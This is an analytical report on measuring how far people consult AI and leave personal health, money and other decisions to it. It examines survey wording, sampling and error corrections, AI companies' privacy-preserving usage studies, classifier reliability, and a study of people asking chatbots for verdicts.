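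Pew's questions about ChatGPT changed in the same way, so they allow a rough check. The share of adults using it was 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026. It grew by 11 points in the last full year under the old wording and by 10 points in the year of the change. A large wording effect would normally cause a visible break in the series, unless real growth shifted by the same amount in the other direction. The trend looks sound, but a forecaster who fits a curve to it should allow for an error of a few points where the wording changed.

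The US Census Bureau's measure of business AI use jumped when the bureau reworded its survey question. Every two weeks, the bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until October 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and from November it asked about use in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that measured use rose from about 10% to 17% as soon as the wording changed. Under the old question, use had grown by 3.9 points over the previous year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), so the rewording added nearly two years' worth of growth at once.

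The bureau didn't assign the two versions at random, so firms could have rushed to adopt AI that same month. This is unlikely, because use then went back to changing gradually, at a higher level. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports use between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026.

The revised American question may still miss much of firms' AI use. The comparable European survey asks firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies for any purpose. European firms are five times as likely to report some use of AI as to report using it in production. Applying that ratio to early 2025, when 7% of American firms reported using AI in production, the St. Louis Fed's economists predicted that about 34% used it for something, twice what the revised question found. They suspect that firms recall fewer uses when asked one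 general question with a few examples than when shown a list, and two supplements to the American survey that used longer lists did find higher rates. Several early papers had taken results from the original, narrower question as evidence that AI was spreading slowly through American business.

### Who answers, and who pays

Gallup's is the only poll in the table with a probability sample of American adults, and it has the lowest result. It also has some of the narrowest wording, so the low result can't be attributed to the sample alone.

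The shortage of retired people in Choukhmane and colleagues' Prolific sample can explain only part of the difference from Gallup's estimate. Only 14% of the sample were retired, compared with 36% of American adults, and none were aged 80 or over. Since retired people use AI less, the sample should overstate use. But even if no retired respondent had asked AI about money, the rate among everyone else would be 56%, and restoring retirees to their proper share would lower the total from 48% to 36%, still well over twice Gallup's figure. Some of the remaining gap may arise because people who do paid tasks online are more comfortable with new software than others of the same age and employment status, a difference that ordinary weighting can't correct.

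J.D. Power's 2025 sample seems to have little or none of this problem. In it, 51% had used AI tools, close to the 55% that Consumer Reports found with a probability sample a few months later. J.D. Power's error is more likely to be in the denominator.

EY's 49% is an average of countries and can't be read as the share of the world's adults who ask AI about their savings. The firm filled quotas for age, gender and location in each market and gave every market equal weight, so a small country counts for as much as India. EY (2026) also says that its results in India, China, Brazil and Japan represent people with internet access, not the general population.

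Careless and dishonest answers distort the follow-up questions most. Suppose 2% of NerdWallet's 2,003 respondents clicked "yes" to everything. Those 40 people would barely change the main result of 26%, but they would all reach the follow-up questions and make up 8% of the 496 people who say they ask AI about money. El Issa and Renter report that 9% of this group had given a chatbot their Social Security number and 10% had shared account numbers. Some people have surely done both, but the 40 false answers could account for nearly all of either figure.

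Screening helps but isn't perfect. Choukhmane and colleagues dropped 48 of their 1,000 respondents for failing either Prolific's check for AI-written answers or a requirement to be minimally specific. In a survey about AI, respondents who have a chatbot fill in the form are almost certainly AI users, though their answers to other questions may be unreliable.

Nearly all the sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject. NerdWallet takes payment from the financial companies on its site, and BestMoney's *Americans Are Asking AI for Money Advice* (2026) carries a notice that the site earns commissions from the brands it lists. J.D. Power, which studies banks' customers, calls AI "a growing threat to traditional channels" in *Retail Banks Expand Financial Advice but Struggle to Drive Sustained Customer Engagement* (2026), where the three-month figure is 53%. An Edward Jones executive told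 InvestmentNews that the public's low trust in AI was good news for advisers.

It is hard to show that these interests changed the numbers. NerdWallet and BestMoney make money in much the same way, but one published 26% and the other 58%. Sponsors have more freedom to choose what they emphasise and when. In June 2026, Credit Karma's article presented findings from August 2025 interviews as "new data". Plotting these polls by publication date would put that point ten months too late.

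### Correcting for wrong answers

Statisticians can estimate how far wrong answers distort a poll if they know its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is how often people who did something say so. It falls when people forget, or when they don't realise that a summary they read was written by AI. Specificity is how often people who didn't do it say they didn't. Bogus respondents lower it, as do people who misread the question or misdate an old conversation.

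The share who say yes is made up of people who did it and report it, plus people who didn't but say they did:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction that epidemiologists use for imperfect diagnostic tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a poll has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, a fifth of users fail to report their use and one non-user in twenty wrongly says yes. An observed 29%, KFF's latest figure for monthly use of AI for health, then becomes (0.29 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 32%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But an observed 5% becomes zero, because non-users' mistaken answers alone would produce it.

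These error rates are only illustrative, and the result for a rare behaviour depends heavily on the true rates. The next table keeps sensitivity at 0.80 and varies specificity.

| Observed share | True share if specificity is 0.95 | If 0.97 | If 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 32% | 34% | 35% |
| 13.5% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| 5% | 0% | 3% | 5% |

The estimate in the top row hardly changes, while the one in the bottom row ranges from nobody to everybody who said yes. Asking AI about money is fairly common, but leaving a consequential decision to it without checking must be rarer, so polls are least reliable for the behaviour that regulators most need to track. A larger sample doesn't help, because it reduces chance error but not the rate of false answers.

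Changes over time are more robust, provided the error rates stay the same, because the false positives cancel when one poll is subtracted from the other. The true change is then the observed change divided by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). With the same illustrative rates, KFF's rise from 17% to 29% would mean that the true share doubled from 16% to 32%, instead of growing by 70%. But if specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.93 between rounds, perhaps because the pollster has switched to a cheaper panel, the observed share will rise by nearly two points even if nobody's behaviour has changed.

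### What makes a poll good enough to track change

A poll that tracks change over time has to keep its question, answer options and method of finding respondents the same in every round. If a question has to change, the pollster can ask a random half of the sample the old version and the other half the new version for one round, to measure how much the change itself shifts the answers. Frequent rounds also help. The Census Bureau's jump was obvious because the survey runs every two weeks. In an annual survey, it would have looked like a year of rapid growth in AI use.

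Pollsters should put the question to all adults, or at least also publish the result as a share of all adults. They should specify a fixed recall period and ask separately about chatbots and AI summaries in search results. They should also distinguish asking AI for an explanation from asking it what to do. Publishing the questionnaire, the interview dates and the denominator of every percentage would have spared readers most of the work needed to interpret J.D. Power's and Credit Karma's figures.

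For rare behaviours, the pollster also needs to estimate the error rates. One way to estimate specificity is to ask about something nobody can have done, such as using a financial app that doesn't exist, and count how many people say they did it. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the pollster needs access to people's real conversations with AI to check their answers.

Gallup's poll for Edward Jones is the best starting point for a series on AI and money, even though AI's place in a list of sources probably makes the poll's figure too low. That bias matters less for tracking change if it stays constant between rounds. The full sample has a margin of sampling error of 1.8 points, so a second round of the same size could detect a change of about 2.5 points in a figure for all adults.

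## What do AI companies' usage records show, and what do they miss?

Usage records contain what people typed, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or honesty. They are the best evidence of which subjects people raise with AI and how often. But conversations and messages are easier to count than individual users, and a company with millions of chats about symptoms usually can't tell which users went on to see a doctor.

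### Counting conversations that nobody reads

Users' chats with AI can cover private matters such as illness and debt, so a company can't simply let researchers browse them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, instead analyses its users' chats with a tool called Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues introduced the tool under its former name in *Clio: Privacy-Preserving Insights into Real-World AI Use* (2024), and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the current process.

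Suppose a man asks Claude whether he can stop taking his blood pressure tablets because they make him dizzy. The tool draws a random sample of conversations from a fixed period, which may include his. Claude then reads each sampled conversation and answers questions that researchers wrote in advance. Some are multiple choice or ask for a number, while others are open-ended, such as "what task is the user working on?" Ordinary software counts whatever it can directly, such as the number of messages.

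The tool adds up the multiple-choice answers. It converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The K-means algorithm then divides the answers into groups, and Claude names and describes each group. The man's conversation might end up in a group about the side effects of prescription drugs.

Finally, the tool drops or merges any group with too few conversations or accounts, and Anthropic's staff check the remaining descriptions for private details. Researchers receive only the descriptions and the totals. To test these protections, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try identifying users from the results. They identified nobody, though they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project.

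The same protections make measurement harder. If only a few people in the sample asked about stopping that drug, their conversations will be merged into a broader group or left out of the results. Anthropic also acknowledges that mistakes are hard to catch, because nobody can read the conversations behind a category.

### What the main studies counted

Four studies provide most of the useful figures. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) and the Stanford study by Shao and colleagues both used Anthropic's tool. *How people use Copilot for Health*, by Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), analysed conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a sample of ChatGPT use for OpenAI. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* summarises those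 results by topic.

| Study | Records | Period | What the classifier looked for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, guidance study | About 639,000 Claude conversations, filtered for unique users | March–April 2026 | Whether people asked what they should do in their personal lives | About 6% did |
| Shao and colleagues | 249,834 Claude conversations | April 25–May 9, 2026 | How much was at stake in the task | 56% of assessable tasks rated "consequential" or higher |
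| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | More than 500,000 Copilot conversations about health | January 2026 | Why people asked about health | 19% concerned symptoms or the care of a condition |
| Chatterji and colleagues | A sample of ChatGPT messages | Up to July 2025 | Topic and purpose | 29% of messages sought "practical guidance" |

### Requests for guidance

Anthropic's guidance study comes closest to counting requests for a decision. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. They then used a classifier to find conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do, often in the form "Should I…?", excluding requests for facts or general opinions. For example, the study would count a question about whether to cancel a follow-up test for a raised liver enzyme, but not one about what the raised enzyme means.

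The classifier found 37,657 such conversations. Health and wellness made up 27% of them, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. Legal questions were part of the remaining 24%. Health guidance made up about 1.6% of all the conversations, and financial guidance about 0.65%.

These shares include some trivial questions, since "health and wellness" presumably covers choosing a workout as well as stopping a drug. Anthropic reports many high-stakes questions about medication doses, infant care, immigration and credit card debt, but doesn't estimate what share of requests they made up. The 1.6% therefore covers requests for health guidance in general, and we don't know how many of them involved consequential decisions.

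The 6% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 29% because "practical guidance" on ChatGPT includes tutoring. Tutoring alone accounts for about a tenth of all messages, according to UNU, and a request for help with algebra doesn't delegate a decision about anyone's life. The 6% also isn't comparable with Anthropic's 2025 finding that 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective", a category that included some roleplay. The rise from 2.9% to 6% reflects a change of definition and isn't evidence of growth.

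### How much is at stake

Shao and colleagues tried to measure stakes directly, using a classifier that placed each task in one of four tiers according to how reversible, visible and damaging it looked. Of the tasks it could assess, 20% were "ephemeral", 24% "operational", 44% "consequential" and 12% "high stakes". The last two tiers make up the 56% in the table.

However, 34% of conversations contained no task the classifier could assess. The 56% is a share of the other 66%, so about 37% of all conversations reached the consequential tier. Anthropic overlooked this in its summary, which says "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks. Newspapers made the same kind of mistake when reporting Gallup's poll on financial advice.

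The study also ranks subjects by their average tier, on a scale from 0 (ephemeral) to 3 (high stakes). Legal and financial guidance had the highest average, 2.14, and about 24% of those conversations were high stakes. Business support averaged 1.75, career support 1.70 and software development 1.37. Personal health and lifestyle guidance averaged 1.19, below both creative writing at 1.25 and the average for all assessable tasks, which works out to 1.48.

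People probably have more to lose from bad medical advice than from a bad short story, despite the ratings. Health may score lower partly because the category includes many harmless questions about diet and exercise. But the scale also gives less weight to private matters. The instructions describe ephemeral tasks as reversible, private and low in impact, and list "external visibility" as one of three factors to consider. The man who stops taking his tablets tells no one and affects mainly himself, so his conversation scores low on visibility. The examples in the instructions come mostly from office work, such as regulatory filings, client emails and software releases, and none is medical.

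The instructions also classify a conversation as unassessable if it is "pure Q&A with no deliverable", meaning that the user doesn't want Claude to produce anything. Many requests for advice could fit that description. If the man asks his question, reads the answer and closes the window, the classifier could reasonably leave his conversation out.

The scale can also overstate a conversation's stakes. In one of the study's sample conversations, taken from a public collection of chats, a user asks for a school presentation on the Rohingya crisis in Myanmar. The researchers rated the task consequential because an audience would hear the presentation and it could affect the student's grade. That definition of stakes is reasonable for a study of how people work with AI, but the tasks it counts as consequential often don't involve a consequential decision about health, money or legal standing.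 The 37% therefore can't be used as the share of conversations that involve such a decision.

A second scale in the study measures how much the user contributed to the conversation, which is different from whose judgement settled the decision. The study classed 72% of conversations as "human leads, AI assists", and found that AI took the larger role in only 4.9% of conversations about personal medical guidance. A conversation counts as "human leads" if the AI needs human input to complete the task. Nobody can get advice about a symptom without describing it, so a patient who describes the symptom and then follows the answer exactly could still count as leading.

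Shao and colleagues also looked at what people did with Claude's output inside the chat. Users accepted it without changes or follow-up questions in 21% of ephemeral tasks but only 13% of high-stakes ones, which suggests they are more careful when more is at stake. But they reworked the output less often in high-stakes tasks than in consequential ones (52% vs. 60%), and in 21% of high-stakes tasks they mainly asked for explanations. The researchers interpret this in two ways. In the results section, they suggest that users were scrutinising the output before relying on it, while in the conclusion they warn that human oversight may be weakening where it matters most. Either could be right, because the researchers couldn't see what people did with the explanations.

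### Health questions on Copilot and ChatGPT

Costa-Gomes and colleagues examined Copilot conversations about health in more detail. One classifier selected conversations about health and fitness, and another sorted more than 500,000 of them by purpose. General health information was the largest category, at 41%. Research and academic work made up 12%, questions about symptoms 11%, medical paperwork 10%, fitness and lifestyle 9%, and questions about conditions and ongoing care 8%. Because the sample contains only health conversations, it doesn't show what share of all Copilot use is about health.

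Symptoms and conditions together make up 19%, which the researchers regard as a minimum for personal health questions because the classifier puts unclear cases under general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may be about to stop taking it. If every conversation in the general information category were personal, the share would be about 60%. Even the 19% includes people who only want to understand a diagnosis, some of whom face no decision.

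Records can still show uses of AI that polls tend to miss. About one in seven of the Copilot conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child or an ageing parent. KFF's poll on use over the past year asked people about their own physical or mental health, so a mother who asks AI only about her baby might answer no. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that Americans sent more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week about someone else's healthcare in October 2026.

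Records also show when people ask. On Copilot, questions about symptoms and emotional wellbeing became more common in the evening and at night. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If people asked at a constant rate around the clock, 62.5% of conversations would fall outside those hours, or 73% if weekends count as closed, so the figure is weak evidence that people turn to AI more when clinics are closed. The Copilot data is better evidence because it shows how the mix of questions changes during the day.

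OpenAI reports the largest numbers. In January 2026, it said that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages were about healthcare. One in four of its more than 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million did so each day. That month, Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) cited an OpenAI figure of more than 230 million people a week asking "health- and wellness-related questions". By July, the company put the number asking health-related questions at more than 300 million, according to *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

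These figures suggest rapid growth, but the rate depends on the starting point. Reaching 300 million in half a year is a 30% increase from 230 million, or 50% from 200 million. The broader January figure is probably the better match for July's wording. Neither calculation shows that ChatGPT's users had become more likely to ask about health, because the total number of users may have grown just as fast. OpenAI would need to publish the share of users who ask, using the same definition each time, to show whether they had.

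### From conversations to people

About a third of American adults told KFF that they had asked AI about their health in the past year, while users seek health guidance in only 1.6% of Claude conversations. These figures are compatible because the poll counts anyone who asked about health even once, however many other conversations they had.

If each conversation is independent of the others, the chance that a person has at least one about health is:

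chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − share of conversations)^(number of conversations)

If each conversation independently has a 1.6% chance of being of a given kind, someone who holds 50 conversations a year, or about one a week, has about a 55% chance of having at least one of that kind (1 − 0.984^50). The chance is 15% with ten conversations and 96% with 200. A small share of conversations can therefore involve most of a chatbot's users.

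Independence is a poor assumption, however, because some people ask about health far more than others. Suppose a fifth of users make all the requests for health guidance, and 8% of their conversations are about health. The overall share is still 1.6%, but only about 20% of users ask at least once in a year, instead of 55%. Illness also comes in episodes, so someone with a new diagnosis might start ten conversations in a week and none for the rest of the year.

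People also differ in how much they use chatbots. If half of users have 10 conversations a year and the other half have 90, the average is still 50, but the share who ask about health at least once falls from 55% to 46%. Each of these patterns means fewer people account for the same number of health conversations, so 55% is better seen as an upper estimate for users who average 50 conversations a year.

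OpenAI has published shares of both messages and people, which allows a rough comparison of the two. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that more than 700 million weekly users were sending over 18 billion messages a week in mid-2025, or about 26 each. If 5% of messages are about healthcare and each message's topic is independent of the others, 73% of users should send at least one healthcare message in a week, but OpenAI reports 25%.

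Much of that gap probably arises because messages in the same conversation tend to be about the same topic. If a quarter of users send all the healthcare messages, they send about five each per week, which could easily be a single conversation. The test shows that the formula shouldn't be applied to messages, but it doesn't measure how badly the formula performs for conversations.

OpenAI's daily and weekly figures suggest that many different people ask about healthcare over a week. On a given day, 40 million people ask, which is 5% of 800 million users. The weekly total would also be 40 million if the same people asked every day, and about 240 million if each day's 5% were a new random sample of users. OpenAI's weekly figure is 200 million, much closer to what random sampling would produce.

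That pattern can't continue for a whole year. If a new random quarter of users asked each week, 94% would have asked within ten weeks, which is more than the American polls suggest. KFF's 32% of adults is about two-thirds of the 49% who use chatbots. That is probably too high to compare with Claude's 1.6%, because KFF counted people who wanted information as well as those who wanted to know what to do. Pew found that 15% of adults, or about 31% of chatbot users, have used chatbots to help decide whether to see a doctor. The formula's 55% falls between KFF's two-thirds and Pew's 31%.

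This agreement is reassuring but weak, because the number of conversations per person is a guess. If people hold 50 conversations a year, the same formula gives 28% for financial guidance, which matches Gallup's low estimate when expressed as a share of chatbot users. If they hold 116, it matches NerdWallet's estimate, which is nearly twice as high. We can't tell from the records which poll is right unless companies also publish how many conversations people hold and how health and money questions are spread among users.

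A company could avoid the formula by sampling people instead of conversations. It would run the classifier on a year of chats from each account in a random sample, then publish the share with at least one request for health guidance. The result would still miss people who use several chatbots or ask while logged out, but it would be far easier to compare with a poll.

### Can the classifiers be trusted?

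All these results depend on an AI model's judgement of what a conversation is about. Anthropic reports that its tool is sensitive to how questions are worded, and that bad wording can put conversations into misleading categories. When researchers at Oxford used the tool, Anthropic withheld all results for one question because it strongly suspected that a wording mistake had produced misleading descriptions.

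Questions that demand an answer for every conversation are especially risky. In an example from Anthropic's appendix, Claude is asked for each user's attitude to running and might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it, because reading is stationary. The remedy is to include an option such as "not applicable". The tool can also exaggerate problems, partly because its instructions encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions to estimate how common something is, and to use the open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains.

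Shao and colleagues ran a small test of their questions before using them on Claude's users. For each question, they labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of AI chats, and compared their labels with the model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first. They then rewrote the questions until the labels matched every time on those same conversations.

A perfect score on the examples used for tuning is weak evidence of accuracy on new conversations. Even ten correct answers out of ten on new examples would prove little, since a classifier that is right 74% of the time would get all ten right about once in 20 attempts. Shao and colleagues then ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but only to check that the answers were spread across the categories, a test that randomly assigned labels would easily pass.

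Using WildChat adds to the uncertainty because its conversations are more casual and creative than Claude's. According to Anthropic, some of the outside researchers' questions worked well on WildChat but produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. More encouragingly, two measures of high-stakes tasks in the Stanford results nearly match. The 12% of assessable tasks rated high stakes equals 7.9% of all conversations, and a separate yes-or-no question about high-stakes tasks flagged 7.8%. But the two questions were similarly worded and answered by the same kind of model, so it may have made the same mistakes both times.

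Other studies did more checking but don't give enough detail to correct their results. Anthropic's researchers checked a small number of the guidance study's classifications by hand, using conversations that people had agreed to share as feedback. Clinical scientists labelled a sample by hand for the Copilot study, which reports that they agreed with the classifier but doesn't report how often.

As in polls, classification errors matter most for uncommon categories. If the guidance classifier mislabeled one in 50 ordinary conversations as requests for guidance, those errors would make up about a third of the 6% it found. The effect on the health figure could be larger or smaller, depending on which conversations were mislabeled. Undercounting is also likely. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude conversations cover several topics, and the guidance study counted each one only under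 its most prominent topic. If someone asks for career advice and then mentions chest pain, the health question may not be counted.

Companies often replace the models they use to classify conversations, and a new model may classify the same conversation differently. A switch between two rounds of measurement could therefore look like a change in users' behaviour and distort estimates of growth. A company can guard against this by running the old and new models on the same conversations for one round.

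### Who and what the records leave out

Each company's records cover only its own users, who don't resemble the public as a whole. Claude's users may ask more about software and less about health than ChatGPT's. Only about 22% of the conversations in Copilot's worldwide sample come from the United States, so the sample isn't directly comparable with American polls. Someone who uses two chatbots appears in both companies' records, so adding the totals together counts that person twice.

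The studies also leave out many accounts. Anthropic's exclude business customers, and Microsoft's excludes business and educational accounts. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which tracks ChatGPT use from July 2024 to September 2026, covers only accounts that individuals generally manage themselves. An employee who asks their employer's chatbot about a lump therefore doesn't appear in these studies.

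A more important gap is the use of Claude in other companies' products. A health app or a bank can build its own assistant on Claude through an API, which lets one program use another. Anthropic excludes all API customers from these studies, so they would not include a patient who asked such an app whether to go to hospital. Shao and colleagues also excluded Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which Claude works as an agent. Chat records are therefore a poor guide to how many tasks people hand over entirely, and will become a worse one if agents start to handle more personal business.

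The largest gap in the records is what people do after the chat. In the guidance study, 22% of people mentioned that they had sought support elsewhere, such as from family, professionals or websites. Some of the other 78% may have done so without mentioning it, because people have no reason to tell a chatbot about every conversation they have had with a doctor. Some may also have checked the answer afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead, and suggests follow-up interviews.

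Some users told Claude that they asked it because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. These comments help show who is at risk, but they come only from users who chose to explain themselves, so they can't be used to reliably estimate what share of users are in this position.

Health records might eventually fill part of the gap. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that eligible American users could connect their medical records and data from Apple Health. If users consented, researchers could in principle check whether people who asked about a symptom later saw a doctor. But people who connect their records are unlikely to be typical, and the records would show only that a visit took place, not whether the chatbot's answer caused it.

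### Outside researchers on company data

Until recently, AI companies controlled both the usage data and the choice of what to study in it. A company that sells an AI assistant has an interest in showing that people find it useful and stay in control, and it can decline to publish results that suggest otherwise. OpenAI's report on healthcare, for example, presents ChatGPT as an ally to patients and proposes changes to medical regulation. This doesn't make the report's figures false, but outsiders can't easily find out what else OpenAI could have counted.

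Anthropic replies that outside researchers can now run their own studies. In a pilot that began in February 2026, it gave three groups access to results from its tool. Shao and colleagues at Stanford studied how people work with Claude, a laboratory at Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much time coding agents save. Anthropic believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data.

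The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules. Researchers were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic also released the totals each group received, so others can reanalyse them.

This largely solves the problem of who chooses the questions. It also lets readers criticize the questions. Shao and colleagues published their full instructions to the classifier, so readers can see that the Stanford scale gives less weight to private matters. Another group could write a scale for health, money and law, and ask whether the user faces a decision, how bad a mistake would be and whether the user says they have checked elsewhere.

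The outside researchers were not fully independent, though. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis and held all the underlying conversations. It also removed or edited some results, mostly descriptions of how people had got around its safeguards. In Stanford's case, this affected about 4% of the conversations reviewed. That is unlikely to change the main findings, but the researchers could not check what was missing.

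The arrangement also made the classifiers harder to improve. Anthropic's staff can revise a question many times over several weeks, using real Claude conversations. The outside groups had to test theirs on WildChat, because a new privacy review for each attempt would have taken too long. Outside studies could be less accurate than Anthropic's, though more independent. A shared set of conversations that users have agreed to release, labelled by people with medical, financial or legal training, would help with both problems.

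*OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides OpenAI's usage totals for anyone to download and reuse. Regular updates make the data better suited to tracking change than a single study. But OpenAI chooses the categories, and broad topics don't separate requests for a decision from requests for information.

The most useful next step for measuring speed would be to repeat an outside study every few months with the same questions and classifier. Anthropic draws a new random sample for each study. These samples can show whether requests for guidance are becoming more common, but not whether individuals are handing over more of their decisions, which requires following the same people over time. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy safeguards before supporting such research.

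## Are people leaving more of each decision to AI, and do they notice?

Polls mostly measure how many people consult AI, and usage records measure how often. How much of each decision people leave to AI can change at a different rate, and the two changes multiply. If twice as many people ask AI about a decision, and the share who let its answer decide rises from 10% to 15%, the number of delegated decisions triples. A poll that asks only whether people consult AI would show a doubling. That share could also fall as people learn where chatbots go wrong, and the poll would then overstate the growth.

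Chat records show what people asked for, but not whether the answer settled their decision. The most detailed evidence comes from a study Cheng and colleagues published in September 2026.

### Asking for a verdict or for help

The researchers say people who ask a chatbot for a verdict are using it as an oracle. They distinguish these requests from requests for help in four kinds of task.

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
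|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Whether a text message means its sender is upset | A few ways to read the message |
| Judging what is right or fair | Whether a manager's criticism was unfair | What might make such criticism fair or unfair |
| Choosing what to do | A plan for this evening | Some options for this evening |
| Writing | An email asking a professor for an extension | Edits to a draft that the user has written |

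The third row comes closest to delegating a decision. As the examples suggest, the study covers personal questions in general, many of which have little at stake. It also leaves out factual questions, so someone who asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller probably wouldn't appear in either column, even if they are about to take it.

The classifier, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorted each message into one of these eight types or a ninth group for everything else. Besides the kappa scores, the researchers report raw agreement above 70%, compared with 11% for random guessing among nine labels. One of them also checked 100 messages that the classifier had put in the ninth group and agreed with 98 of the labels. The choice of model matters somewhat, since agreement with one of the two human labellers was 0.65 for Gemini but 0.56 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

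The rules define a request for a verdict narrowly. If someone describes a painful quarrel but doesn't ask anything, the classifier doesn't count the message, even though the person may well be hoping to hear who was right.

### Two public collections of chats

The researchers first applied the classifier to WildChat, whose ChatGPT conversations date from February 2023 to May 2024. They kept 60,376 English messages with some personal element, and 18% of these fell into one of the eight types. They also applied it to ThoughtTrace, 8,526 messages that other researchers gathered from 1,058 people in 2026, where the figure was 38%.

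When people wanted to understand someone or to know what was right, they asked for a verdict, rather than help in forming their own judgement, more than 90% of the time in both WildChat and ThoughtTrace. They asked for a verdict less often when deciding what to do, 44% of the time in WildChat and 45% in ThoughtTrace. The collections are at least 18 months apart, but their users, topics and AI models also differed, so the similar figures are only weak evidence that the habit hasn't changed.

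In WildChat, requests for verdicts on what something meant and what was right both grew as a share of personal questions, while requests for options shrank. Requests for the AI to decide did not grow significantly. When each type is measured as a share of all messages, only the growth in requests for verdicts on what something meant remains statistically significant. WildChat also over-represents heavy users, so it is a poor guide to how the public's habits changed.

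In ThoughtTrace, people under 34 sought verdicts more often than older people, and men did so more often than women. Younger adults are also the most likely to ask AI about their health, so the people who consult AI most may also leave the most of each decision to it.

### Fifty-two chat histories

To see how people use chatbots in private, the researchers built a website that analyses a person's whole ChatGPT or Claude history. Participants uploaded their histories, looked at charts of their habits and sent the researchers labels for their messages, but not the conversations. The 52 people who finished contributed labels for 140,834 messages, written between December 2022 and August 2026.

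The researchers grouped the messages into three-month periods and found that requests for verdicts made up a growing share of personal questions, with a correlation of r = 0.80 between the share and time. An r of 1 would mean the share rose in a perfectly straight line, and an r of 0 would mean it had no linear trend. The correlation was 0.72 for asking the AI to decide and 0.92 for asking what something meant. Requests for options became less common (r = −0.63).

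These correlations measure how steady the rise was, not how large. A share that climbs from 10% to 11% in a straight line has an r of 1. Shares of all messages, including those in the ninth group, are the most useful figures for the size of the change. Requests for verdicts rose from 7.3% of messages in the first period to 13.0% in the last. But this rise was less steady (r = 0.42), and a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 11% of the time if there were no trend.

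The starting figure of 7.3% is also very uncertain, because it represents six of only 82 messages, all from three people. Even if those messages were independent, the margin of error would run from about 3% to 15%, which includes the final figure of 13.0%. The final figure is much more reliable, because it is based on 23,714 messages from all 52 people.

The way the researchers chose participants could also produce a rise, even if reliance among the public were falling. Participants had to use a chatbot regularly for personal matters and have more than 50 past conversations, which would have excluded anyone who tried asking ChatGPT for advice in 2023 and then stopped. The 52 histories are therefore better evidence of how reliance develops among people who keep using chatbots than of how it is changing among the public.

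The trend also depends on the subject. In the two years to August 2026, the odds that a message asked the AI to decide rose by 35% a year for messages about work or learning, but didn't rise for messages about relationships. Most of the personal questions were about work or relationships, and the researchers report trends only for those two, although the classifier had separate categories for health, money and legal matters. Their results therefore can't show whether people are handing over more of their consequential decisions.

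### New users or changed habits

An average can rise without anyone changing their behaviour. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users in its first year, and each asks for a verdict in 20% of their personal questions. A year later, they still do so 20% of the time, but 100 new users do so 40% of the time. If everyone asks the same number of questions, the average has risen from 20% to 30%.

The average can also hide a real change. If the original users go from asking for a verdict 20% of the time to 30%, but an equal number of newcomers ask for one only 10% of the time, the average stays at 20%.

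This difference matters for forecasting delegation because a rise that comes from newcomers will end when they stop arriving, but habits can keep changing after everyone has joined.

Both can happen at once. Suppose the original users in the first example had gone from 20% to 24%. The average across both groups would then have risen by 12 points, three times the rise among the original users. Repeated random samples of conversations would show only the 12-point rise, and researchers would have to follow the same people to find the 4-point one. Companies could also group users by when they signed up, which removes newcomers from the comparison without tracking individuals. But people who dislike a product tend to leave, so over time each group is left with its most satisfied members.

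The correlation of 0.80 pools everyone's messages in each period, even though the donated histories follow the same people over time. The number of people rose from three to 52, so some of the trend may come from who had started using a chatbot by then. Comparing each person's messages with their own earlier ones would be a better test. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their trends can't fully separate changes in behaviour from changes in who is using AI or in the AI models.

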